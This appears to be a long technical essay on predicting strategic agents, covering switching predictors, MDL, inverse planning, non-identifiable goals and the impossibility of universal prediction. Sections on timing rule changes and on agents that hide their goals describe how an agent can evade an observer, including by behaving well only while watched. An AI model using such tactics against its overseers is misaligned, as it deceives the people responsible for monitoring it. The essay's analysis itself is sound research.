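With weights $\pi(i) = 1/(i(i+1))$, the observer loses at most $\log_2 i(i+1)$ bits more than someone who knew when the change would happen. For a change at move 41, this bound is 10.7 bits. In general, the excess is at most about $2\log_2 n$ bits, and Grünwald and Roos note that better weights can reduce it to the order of $\log\log n$. The full version allows any number of changes among any list of predictors.

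Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth had already published a similar method in 1998, called fixed share. The observer keeps a weight for each of $N$ predictors and updates the weights in the usual way after each round. Each predictor then gives up a fraction $\alpha$ of its weight, which the observer divides among the others. A predictor that has done badly for a long time therefore keeps enough weight to recover quickly. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, give the guarantee. Compared with the best sequence of predictors that changes $c$ times in $n$ rounds, fixed share has a regret of at most

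$$\log_2 N + c\log_2(N-1) + (n-1)\,H(\alpha^*,\alpha),$$

where $\alpha^* = c/(n-1)$ is the actual rate of change and $H(\alpha^*,\alpha) = -\alpha^*\log_2\alpha - (1-\alpha^*)\log_2(1-\alpha)$. If the observer guesses the rate correctly, each change costs about $\log_2(n/c) + 1.4 + \log_2(N-1)$ bits. Herbster and Warmuth's method also works for many measures of loss other than log loss, as *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) notes.

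Two predictors, the original rule and its opposite, each have an error rate of 0.15. The agent follows the first for 40 moves and then the second for another 40, with 6 exceptions in each stretch. An observer who stays with the original rule loses about 119 bits, while the coin model has a loss of 80. With $\alpha = 1/79$, fixed share has a loss of at most 57.5 bits, of which 8.7 come from not knowing when the agent would change. If the moves just before the change fitted the original rule, an observer using fixed share guesses wrong three times and then follows the new rule.

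### Timing the changes

An agent that knows it is being predicted can exploit these losses, for example by changing more often. If the agent in the example changed every 10 moves instead of once in 80, fixed share's guaranteed upper bound on loss would rise to about 84 bits even with the best $\alpha$. That is worse than the coin model, though the actual loss could be lower. The observer could also add a model that changes every 10 moves, but the agent can evade it by changing at irregular intervals.

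The agent can also save a rare change of rule for the rounds with the highest stakes, and guarantees on total loss don't prevent this. Suppose the stakes rise from 1 penny to 20 for three rounds after move 40, and the agent changes its rule then. The observer guesses wrong in those three rounds and loses 60 pennies, more than it could have won in the first 40 moves. The agent can do this without knowing the observer's weights, as long as it knows that the observer relies on the record and when the stakes will rise.

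A larger $\alpha$ shortens the delay but worsens the forecasts while the agent is consistent. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and an agent that never changes, the extra loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.15 bits a move, which would reduce the rule's advantage over the coin from 0.39 bits a move to 0.24.

Koolen and de Rooij describe methods that learn the rate of change from the data, let it fall over time, or allow changes to come in clusters. These improve the guarantee when past changes help predict future ones. An agent that holds back its first change until the stakes are high gives the observer no earlier changes to learn from. But waiting longer doesn't help the agent much. Under the weights $1/(i(i+1))$, an observer who has seen no change in 1,000 rounds would need about four contrary moves to switch to the opposite rule, and about eight after a million. The main danger to the observer is that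 the stakes vary, so a model of the stakes would be more useful than a method that switches faster. An agent that can simulate the observer's calculations is harder to predict, since it can contradict every guess.

### One model or a weighted average

Selecting one model instead of averaging is often the only practical option, because even approximating the mixture well can take a lot of computation, as *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* notes.

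In the worst case, selecting one model leads to much more total error than predicting with the mixture. Poland and Hutter prove in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* that MDL forecasts converge to the true probabilities if the true source is in the class, but the bound on their total error is exponentially larger than the mixture's. For a true source with weight $w$, the mixture's bound grows with $\ln(1/w)$ and the MDL bound with $1/w$. Leaving out constant factors, these are 3.5 and 32 for a 5-bit rule, and 69 and about $10^{30}$ for a 100-bit policy.

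A list of 32 rules, each 5 bits long, shows how the gap arises. Rule 1 predicts a 0 in round 1 and a 1 in every other round, rule 2 predicts a 0 only in round 2, and so on up to rule 31. Rule 32 always predicts a 1, and the agent follows it. An observer who uses the first rule on the list that still fits will be wrong 31 times in a row, because each mistake eliminates only one rule. The weighted average favours a 1 from the start, since 31 of the 32 rules predict it. Its total log loss is 5 bits, and the only round in which it doesn't favour a 1 is round 31, when the two remaining rules disagree.

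The difference is much smaller once one model has a clear lead. In the 40-move example, the rule is 7.8 bits ahead of the coin, and averaging the two would change a forecast of 0.85 by less than 0.002. Selection is riskiest early, when many rules fit about equally well. How the observer uses the selected model also matters. Poland and Hutter identify at least three ways to forecast with MDL, one of which converges only if the selection eventually settles on one model.

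Using the single shortest program as the model can also make forecasts inaccurate. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, studies a predictor that gives a record $x$ the probability $2^{-Km(x)}$, where $Km(x)$ is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$. These values are very close to those of Solomonoff's mixture, but a forecast is the ratio of two of them, and small discrepancies can change the ratio a lot. For deterministic computable sources the forecasts converge, and the probability given to the symbol that occurs approaches 1 quickly, though the probability given to the other symbol may fall slowly. For random sources the forecasts don't converge in general. Program lengths are whole numbers, so every forecast is a power of two and none can equal 0.7, for example. The method is therefore poorly suited to an agent with a mixed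 strategy. The rule with an error rate avoids this problem because its model includes the randomness.

### When no model on the list is true

All these convergence results assume that the class includes the agent's actual policy, but a practical list of rules with constant error rates almost certainly leaves it out.

Rissanen thought this did little harm, since a model that compresses the record well is useful whether or not it is true. Grünwald and John Langford found a serious exception in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, published in 2007. They constructed an infinite list of false models, one of which is clearly the best approximation and predicts best by several measures. MDL tends to select a worse model however much data there is, and Bayesian inference can fail in the same way.

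That example was artificial, but *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows the same problem in ordinary linear regression. The model assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, but in the data its size varied. As the sample grew, Bayesian inference put its weight on models with more and more variables. When the list of models is finite, MDL eventually finds the best one, but Grünwald and Roos report that it may choose arbitrarily bad ones even on fairly large samples. They add that de Heide found the same problem in some real data sets.

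If the true source is on the list, the probability that any given rival will compress the record by $K$ bits more than it does is at most $2^{-K}$. If the true source is missing, this bound may not hold for the best available model, and worse models can keep compressing the record better, which makes the failures above possible. The mixture's regret bound for log loss still holds, but it doesn't guarantee that the selected model is good.

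Strategic agents are likely to cause similar trouble. If an agent takes more care when more money is at stake, its error rate will vary, much as the noise varied in Grünwald and van Ommen's data. More observation may not help. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that more data reduces the influence of the starting weights but generally not the effect of a wrong model.

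The most common repair is to make the observer learn more slowly. Before updating the weights, the observer takes the probability that each model gave the data and raises it to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate, which is usually less than 1. With the error rate fixed at 0.15, the rule in the 40-move example encodes the data in 15.6 fewer bits than the coin. Setting $\eta = \tfrac12$ halves this difference to 7.8 bits, and subtracting the 5 bits needed to describe the rule leaves it 2.8 bits ahead. Standard Bayesian and MDL methods cannot learn $\eta$ from the data, so Grünwald and van Ommen propose a separate procedure, SafeBayes, which lowers $\eta$ when the weights fail to concentrate on a few models. They describe its results on their data as "quite encouraging".

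Jewson reviews several alternatives. With coarsened posteriors, the observer assumes that the data only approximately match what the model would produce. A single very surprising observation can dominate the result under log loss, so other methods replace log loss with a measure that limits the influence of outliers. In matching pennies, the observer could score rules by their number of wrong guesses. However, a single learning rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once, and a new loss function has no natural scale, so the observer must decide how much weight to give it relative to the starting weights.

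The repairs also address bad descriptions of a source's behaviour, not sources that react to being described. A lower learning rate makes the observer slower to trust the 40-move rule, but also slower to revise its predictions when the agent abandons the rule.

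## The case for describing an agent by its goal

If an agent playing matching pennies reverses its rule when the stakes rise from 1 penny to 20, its goal may still be to win as many pennies as possible over the match. An observer who knows the stakes and attributes this goal to the agent has a reason to expect the reversal, even though the record contains no earlier reversal.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this method of prediction the "intentional stance". Someone who takes it treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it probably believes and wants, and expects it to do whatever serves those wants. Someone who takes the physical stance instead predicts the system from what it is made of and the laws of physics. A chess player takes the intentional stance towards a chess computer by looking for its best move and ignoring its circuits.

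In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) connects the stance with compression. He counts a pattern in data as real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data point by point. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. An observer who treats certain clusters of cells as moving objects can predict the grid without working out the state of every cell. Dennett argues that beliefs and desires are real patterns in what people do. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* extends this account to how people learn about their surroundings from their senses.

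Robert Nozick imagined an alien that can compute every physical cause and so doesn't need to describe agents by their goals. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett replied that the alien would still miss something real. An observer who sees only an agent's outputs can't compute the physical causes anyway, because the physical details are hidden.

Describing an agent by its goal saves bits when the goal replaces many separate rules. Describing a thermostat by the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees saves nothing, because the rule "heat when the room is below 20" is just as short. This puts in terms of code length Jonathan Bennett's argument in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that talk of goals is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common.

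### From a goal to a forecast

Inverse planning infers an agent's goal from the actions it chose to reach that goal, which reverses ordinary planning. In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from actions. The reward function assigns a number to each state or action according to how much the agent wants it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem formally in 2000.

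The observer first needs a model of how a goal leads to actions. A common choice makes better actions more likely without ruling out mistakes:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing goal $g$ as well as possible. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and at very high values it almost never picks a worse one.

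The observer gives each goal a starting weight $P(g)$ and updates it by Bayes' rule, as in any mixture:

$$P(g \mid \text{record}) \propto P(g)\prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, g).$$

To forecast the next action, the observer averages over the goals:

$$P(a \mid s, \text{record}) = \sum_g P(a \mid s, g)\,P(g \mid \text{record}).$$

The hypotheses in this mixture are goals, and the usual regret bound applies, with $P(g)$ as the weight of the true goal.

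Suppose an agent walks on a grid of seven by seven street corners, numbered by column and row from the bottom left. It is heading for either a café at (5,5) or a library at (5,1), and the observer considers the two equally likely. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives, and $\beta = 1$. A step away from the goal makes the journey two steps longer than a step towards it, so it is $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, times as likely. Where two of the four directions lead closer to the goal, the agent takes each of them with probability 0.44 and each of the other two with probability 0.06.

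The agent starts at (2,3) and goes east, north, east, north. The steps east fit both goals equally well. Each step north favours the café by a factor of $e^2$, so the two together raise the weight on the café from 0.5 to 0.98.

The next day the observer sees the agent at (6,5), one block east of the café, where it has never been. The model gives a step west probability 0.71. A table of what the agent did at each corner has no entry for (6,5), so it gives each direction 1/4. A table that pools the moves from all corners does worse, because it contains only steps east and north, which both lead away from the café.

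A table with one direction for every corner would take about 84 bits, while naming one of the 49 corners as the goal takes 5.6 bits. The saving is this large only if the observer already has a street map and a method for finding routes. Otherwise, the description must include those too.

The choice of $\beta$ also matters. The observer needs 4.1 bits to encode a step away from the true goal with $\beta = 1$, and 9.7 bits with $\beta = 3$. The higher value saves only about 0.2 bits on a step in a good direction. An observer who overestimates the agent's competence therefore predicts good steps slightly better but detours much worse.

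### How people infer goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason this way. They showed volunteers animations of "aliens", drawn as dots, moving through simple mazes, and compared the volunteers' judgements with four models. The first model gave each alien one fixed goal, the second allowed the goal to change, and the third allowed a stop on the way to the final goal. The fourth was a simple heuristic in which the alien's goal was whatever it had just moved towards.

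In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations that paused partway and rated how likely each of three marked goals was. In the second, another 16 saw longer paths and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by one alien, then rated which of two paths it would take from a new starting point. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings, after a correction for overfitting.

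| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, since most of the paths clearly indicated one goal. It failed when the latest steps were ambiguous but the earlier ones weren't. For example, some aliens walked around a wall that had a gap in it. The volunteers took this detour as evidence against a goal that was quicker to reach through the gap, but the heuristic no longer took the detour into account.

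The third experiment is closest to forecasting an agent in a new situation. The models with changing goals predicted poorly there because they treated every detour as a change of goal and so predicted more changes. The model with a stop on the way treated repeated detours through the same square as part of one stable plan. But any path fits some sufficiently complicated goal, so the model needs a penalty for extra stops. Baker and colleagues supply this penalty by giving simple goals more starting weight.

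These correlations are with people's judgments about paths the experimenters drew, so they are good evidence that people predict by attributing goals but only indirect evidence that those predictions are accurate. No single model was best in all three experiments, so an observer would also have to know which kind of goal to look for.

### Deciding whether a source has a goal

Baker and colleagues told their volunteers that the dots were intelligent. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask how an observer could decide whether something is intelligent from its behaviour alone. They call a source a device if its best description is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if its best description is a goal that it pursues. The observer builds one mixture of devices and one of agents, gives each mixture a starting weight of one half, and updates the weights by Bayes'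 rule.

One test of this idea used a triangle moving on a grid with four coloured balloons. If the triangle was a device, it could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which still allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. If it was an agent, it was heading for one of the balloons and made mistakes at some rate. The figures below are code lengths, converted to bits.

| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
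|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The agent description is 9.9 bits shorter for the straight path, which makes it nearly a thousand times more probable than the device description. It remains more probable even for a very inefficient route, because the balloon was hard to reach by reacting to nearby cells. For the path with two targets, the agent mixture allowed the goal to change. If the goal cannot change, the agent description takes 132.9 bits and the device description is more probable.

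The random path gets a probability of 0.92 of being a device, but neither description is good. Describing it as 100 moves, each chosen by a fair four-way lottery, takes 200 bits, fewer than either mixture. An observer who compares only the two mixtures could miss this.

Orseau and colleagues chose the paths by hand and gave the observer the four possible goals, so the results illustrate the method without showing that it works on natural behaviour. Whether the observer judges a system to be an agent also depends on which descriptions are readily available to it. A universal mixture over devices already contains programs that plan, so it can describe any computable agent as a device by including one planning program, and describing the agent by its goal saves only a fixed number of bits. Goals save much more for an observer with limited computing power, whose list of devices contains no planners.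 But if the planner's length isn't counted for that observer, almost everything may look like an agent, so Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing agent descriptions.

### One policy, opposite goals

An observer who doesn't know an agent's competence has to infer it together with the agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the observer can't do this reliably by preferring short descriptions.

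They divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. The observed policy is $\pi = p(R)$. Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any policy, because some planner will turn the one into the other. Three such pairs are particularly easy to construct:

- a planner that ignores its reward and always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything
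- a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward function of the second pair multiplied by −1.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate, since none of them captures what people would ordinarily mean by the agent's goal. To show that they are short, take the shortest program for the intended pair $(p,R)$. A few extra instructions apply $p$ to $R$ and obtain $\pi$. A few more wrap $\pi$ in one of the three constructions. So for each degenerate pair $(p',R')$,

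$$K(p',R') \le K(p,R) + c,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program and $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. The same argument works from any other pair that produces $\pi$, including the simplest one. The degenerate pairs are therefore within $c$ bits of the shortest description possible.

The intended pair of planner and reward also has an opposite that produces the same policy. The opposite pair multiplies the reward by −1 and uses a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before planning, so the two changes cancel. Its program is at most slightly longer. Describing an agent as competent and wanting coffee therefore has nearly the same complexity as describing it as perfectly incompetent and wanting to avoid coffee.

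Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Perhaps she wants his money and thinks, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing and thinks his hand is better because he seems confident. Her call fits both explanations, though the goals are opposites.

One reply is that "within a constant" is too loose, because with weights of $2^{-K}$, a pair that is 10 bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. If the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, the degenerate pairs would have to contain it and add something, so they would get less weight. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the intended pair to be much longer than the minimum, because it has to specify how large each human bias is and which departures from the best action count as biases. This is a conjecture, which they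 support by pointing to disagreement between cultures about what is rational and the failure of past attempts to find a simple rule. Even a long description could be the shortest one that generates the policy, so the reply may still work against the degenerate pairs.

It is less effective against the opposite pair. Minimising a cost is no harder to program than maximising a reward, so which version is a few bits shorter may depend on the programming language. Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't solve it either, because one degenerate pair can be used in some states and another in the rest.

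### When the situation or the agent's abilities change

Much of this ambiguity is harmless to an observer who only wants forecasts, because all the pairs produce the same policy and so give the same forecast in every situation the policy covers. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict the agent perfectly. Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes taking a stance to predict people from taking one to find out what they want, and the theorem is about finding out what they want.

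Real observers have only a partial record of an agent's behaviour, but goals can still help them predict the rest. In the street grid, the shortest program for the whole policy probably contains a map, a route finder and the location of the café. Labelling that program "a planner that ignores its reward" doesn't change its prediction for a corner the agent has never visited.

The labels matter once something changes that the policy didn't cover. For example, builders might close the street between (6,5) and the café, or a competent guide might take over the planning and choose the best route to whatever has the highest value under the agent's reward function.

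| Description of the agent | Forecast after the street closes | Forecast with a competent guide |
|---|---|---|
| Intended pair | walks round to the café | takes the shortest route to the café |
| Ignores its reward, which is zero | still tries to go west | none, since all routes are equally good |
| Rewarded for following the old policy | still tries to go west | follows the old policy |
| Lowest immediate reward, signs reversed | still tries to go west | breaks the old policy at every step |
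| Opposite of the intended pair | walks round to the café | stays away from the café |

The opposite pair still predicts correctly after the street closes, because its two reversals cancel on any map. Its predictions fail when the planner changes but the reward doesn't. An agent's planner changes when the agent learns, gets better advice or acquires new tools, so an observer of a long game needs to separate the agent's goal from its skill in pursuing it.

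People seem to predict easily what someone will do when a street is closed. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants expect a moving figure to keep taking the most efficient route to its goal even after the obstacles change. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe make the same kind of prediction from an inferred goal. Armstrong and Mindermann would answer that people can do this because they share assumptions about what others want and how they reason, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. An observer can adopt the same assumptions, but they are most reliable for agents that resemble people.

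### Which goals behaviour can identify

Even when the observer knows how the agent plans, several rewards may fit its behavior. Some of this ambiguity makes no difference. For example, doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves $\beta Q$ unchanged, so an observer with the wrong $\beta$ can still infer the right goal, with the rewards scaled incorrectly.

Other ambiguities don't affect the forecast until the options change. Suppose the agent also gains a penny for every step east and loses one for every step west. The total from any walk depends only on where it starts and ends, so as long as every walk ends at the same café, the pennies add the same amount to every route and don't change the forecast. If a second café opens further east, the agent with the extra reward may go there while the agent without it goes to the nearer one.

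Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which rewards remain indistinguishable for three standard kinds of agent. One always acts optimally, one follows the exponential formula above, and one balances reward against keeping its actions random. Unlike some earlier work, their analysis lets the reward depend on where a step leads as well as where it starts, as the eastward pennies do. They also report a result by Cao and colleagues that watching an agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity. In the street example, adding a second café would provide another environment.

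More environments don't necessarily help when the observer's model of the planner is wrong. In most models, people discount future rewards at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but a large body of psychology contradicts both assumptions. Consistent mistakes are the most misleading. If a walker means to go to the café but gives in to temptation at a bakery every time, an observer whose model allows only random mistakes will infer that the bakery was part of the plan. The observer's forecasts will be good until the walker finds a route that avoids the bakery. The observer will then predict a detour back to it, but the walker may have chosen the new route to escape temptation.

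The observer can also be wrong about what the agent is able to do. The volunteers who saw an alien walk around a wall with a gap in it drew a conclusion from the fact that it didn't go through the gap. That conclusion doesn't follow if the alien didn't know the gap was there. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which errors about the available options sometimes have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

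Researchers have tried to improve the models of human behaviour by adding known biases or by learning the planner from data. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors. No model will be exactly right, so *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and the later paper by Skalse and Abate derive conditions for how far an agent may depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. To apply these conditions, an observer needs some idea of how the real agent departs from the model.

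### Agents that know their goals are under study

A strategic agent can also choose what its actions reveal. On the street grid, the walker at (2,3) could have gone east three times instead of alternating east and north. Those steps lead equally towards the café and the library, so the observer's weights would stay at one half each. The walker would reach (5,3), two blocks from either place, without revealing its goal or lengthening its journey. The observer would then give north and south a probability of 0.40 each. An agent that behaves well only while observed exploits the same kind of ambiguity.

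An agent that hides its goal usually achieves less of it when the possible goals call for different actions. The longer the agent keeps up the pretence, the more it loses, which limits how long a decoy is worthwhile. The loss may be small if the stakes are low at first and high later.

In matching pennies, the agent's goal is known, but it isn't enough to determine a forecast. Suppose the agent expects the predictor to play 1 with probability 0.7. Playing 0 then earns the agent 0.4 of a penny on average and playing 1 earns −0.4, so with $\beta = 2$ the model forecasts a 0 with probability 0.83. If the agent expects an even split, both moves earn zero on average and the forecast is one half. The predictor therefore needs to know the agent's beliefs about the predictor as well as the agent's goal.

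The same difficulty affects the forecast that the agent will change its rule when the stakes rise to 20 pennies. The change is profitable only if the observer still expects the agent to use the old rule. An observer who foresees the change will play against the new rule, and an agent that expects this does better by keeping the old one.

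## The case that no predictor works against every agent

A source can defeat a predictor without reasoning about its observer. Putnam's diagonal argument applies to every predictor a computer can run. He published it in 1963 to criticise Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalise inductive reasoning.

Sterkenburg presents the argument as a conflict between two requirements for a universal predictor, that it be computable and that its forecasts converge to the correct symbols on every computable sequence. No predictor meets both. Given any computable predictor, a program can calculate the predictor's forecast for the first symbol and output a symbol to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. One always exists, because the two probabilities add up to 1. The program then adds this symbol to the record, calculates the next forecast, and repeats this for ever.

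The resulting sequence is computable because a program prints it, but the predictor loses at least 1 bit on every symbol. Like an oblivious adversary, the program computes the predictor's forecasts itself instead of observing them, so it would print the same sequence even if the observer switched to another predictor.

### A sequence built against Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule is easy to defeat. After $t$ symbols, $k$ of them 1s, it predicts that the next symbol is 1 with probability $(k+1)/(t+2)$. If the program outputs a 1 whenever the rule gives both symbols equal probability, its output begins as follows.

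| Symbols so far | Forecast probability of a 1 | Symbol the program outputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 |

The sequence alternates for ever. Over the first 100 symbols Laplace's rule loses 103 bits, 3 more than a fair-coin forecast.

A slightly richer predictor keeps one count of the symbols that follow a 0 and another of those that follow a 1. It loses only about 12 bits on the same 100 symbols. But the program can also run Putnam's construction against this predictor, and then it prints 1, 1, 0 and repeats 1, 1, 0, 0 forever after that. A predictor that uses the previous two symbols learns this pattern, but it also fails on some other sequence.

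Legg (2006) proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that every simple predictor that guesses a single symbol at each step fails on some simple sequence. The shortest program for that sequence is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor's shortest program, because it needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse each guess. Making the guesses random doesn't remove the problem, since the program can estimate the probability of each guess and output the symbol that the predictor is less likely to choose.

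### Levin's wider class

The universal mixture converges on every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable. Levin's wider class of rules seemed to avoid this problem because it includes programs that may run for ever without producing the next symbol. Such programs are hard to contradict, since a program that waits for their answer in order to output the opposite may wait for ever and print no sequence. Levin's class can therefore contain its own universal mixture, unlike the class of computable predictors, whose mixture always lies outside it.

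The drawback is that the probabilities of the two possible next symbols may add up to less than 1. The missing amount is the chance that the output stops, which has no obvious meaning when the observer knows that another symbol is coming.

The escape also fails because, as Sterkenburg proves, no program can approximate the mixture's forecasts from below, meaning with estimates that never decrease. A program can approximate the mixture's probability for a whole record this way. But a forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, and the estimated ratio may fall when the estimate of the denominator rises.

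Suppose a program could accurately estimate the mixture's forecasts. It could then build a sequence by adding 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 exceeds one half, adding a 0 instead, and repeating these steps for ever. The estimate must always pass one half eventually, because the mixture learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of 1s. The sequence is computable because a program builds it, so the mixture's forecasts are guaranteed to converge to the correct ones. But they never do, because the mixture gives a 1 more than half the probability just before every 0.

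A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the correct forecast, without ever indicating how close they are. Widening the class again to include every such predictor doesn't help, because Putnam's construction still works if the program has access to an imaginary device that determines which programs halt. Sterkenburg notes that the same happens at every higher level.

An observer who has to bet must stop at some estimate. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the forecasts are computable too, and Putnam's argument applies to them. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method, and that anyone who uses a real predictor should ask what it assumes about the source. The proof makes this hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how many real agents violate a good predictor's assumptions.

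A predictor can partly avoid this problem if it is allowed to sometimes make no guess. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes a method that Podnieks published in 1975. After $n$ symbols, the predictor runs roughly the first $\log_2 n$ programs from a numbered list of all programs. If one of them reproduces the record and gives a next symbol, the predictor guesses that symbol. Otherwise it makes no guess. Each program can cause only one wrong guess, so there are at most about 20 wrong guesses in a million symbols. On every computable sequence, the proportion of rounds with a wrong guess or no guess approaches zero.

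This guarantee holds, but it takes effect very slowly. The predictor considers program number 50 only after $2^{50}$ symbols, about $10^{15}$, and until then it may make no prediction in any round. In matching pennies, the observer has to move even when there is no prediction.

### Forecasters who cannot stay calibrated

Statisticians reached a similar conclusion from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid proved that forecasters who update consistent probabilities by Bayes' rule must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any choice of starting probabilities would keep a forecaster calibrated for every possible sequence of weather, but he did not rule it out.

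Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed in one page that no predictor works against every agent. In his example, each day's true chance of rain depends on the forecast $x$. If $x$ is at most 0.5, the true chance is $x + 0.5$. If $x$ is higher, the true chance is $1 - x$. A forecast of 0.3 then produces a true chance of 0.8, and a forecast of 0.8 produces a true chance of 0.2. No forecast equals the chance it produces, and in the long run it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast.

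In "The impossibility of inductive inference", a comment on Oakes, Dawid concludes that there is "no universal algorithm" for induction (quoted in Sterkenburg 2017). The argument also works without chance. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), Belot imagines that it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below one half. It then snows on every day with a low forecast and on no day with a high one, so the forecaster fails even a test that sorts days into only two groups.

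Mark Schervish, who also commented on Oakes, showed that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences, and that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecaster fails. The second result matters for Dawid's theory of probability. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) proves that two forecasters who both pass a strict calibration test must eventually agree, and treats their shared forecasts as the correct probabilities for that sequence. No computable forecaster passes this test on the sequences in Schervish's second result.

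Dawid replied that these sequences are rare, because any computable Bayesian forecaster gives the whole set of them probability zero. Belot answered with a topological notion of size. Two players take turns adding any number of symbols to a sequence, and the second player wants the forecaster to fail. Whatever the first player adds, the second can contradict the forecasts until the average error in one of the two groups reaches 0.25. If the average error in both groups was zero beforehand, a contrary stretch as long as the whole earlier record is always enough. The second player can do this on every turn, so the forecaster never becomes calibrated. Sequences on which a given forecaster fails are therefore typical in the topological sense.

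Neither measure is a good guide to strategic agents, because an agent doesn't pick its outputs at random from all possible sequences. Dawid's reply is reassuring when the forecaster's own probabilities describe the source's outputs well, but an evader can aim for a sequence in the set of probability zero. Belot's result suggests that the evader could do this by behaving normally for as long as it likes and then contradicting the forecasts for long enough to spoil the forecaster's record.

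An evader may not need to target a particular predictor. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (V'yugin, 2008) gives a single probabilistic algorithm that, with probability close to 1, produces a sequence for which every computable forecaster, including those that randomise, is miscalibrated on part of the sequence. Such a sequence is worse for forecasters than fair coin flips, on which a constant forecast of one half stays calibrated.

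### The size and speed of a good predictor

Predictors face a limit even if they only have to learn simple sequences rather than every computable one. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits must itself have a program of at least about $n$ bits. If its program were much shorter, the sequence that reverses its guesses would have a program of fewer than $n$ bits, and the predictor would fail on a sequence it was supposed to learn. So no short rule can predict all moderately complex agents.

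Large enough predictors exist. About $n + 2\log_2 n$ bits are enough if they include the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that print endless sequences. The predictor runs all the short programs until that many have produced enough symbols, then uses one that matches the record to predict what comes next. But no general method can calculate this number, so somebody would have to supply it. Legg also proves that, beyond a certain complexity, mathematicians working in a given formal system can't prove that any particular predictor has this power. He puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and programming language.

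A complex agent can be easy to predict. If an agent outputs a million irregular symbols and then only 0s, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about every symbol after the first million. If a computable sequence is hard for all simple predictors, the reason is the time needed to compute it.

Legg constructs a short predictor that learns every sequence whose $n$th symbol takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute for all but finitely many $n$. After seeing $n$ symbols, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps, finds the first one whose output matches those symbols, and predicts that program's next symbol. Putnam's argument still gives a sequence that defeats this predictor, but computing that sequence's $n$th symbol takes at least $2^n$ steps for infinitely many $n$.

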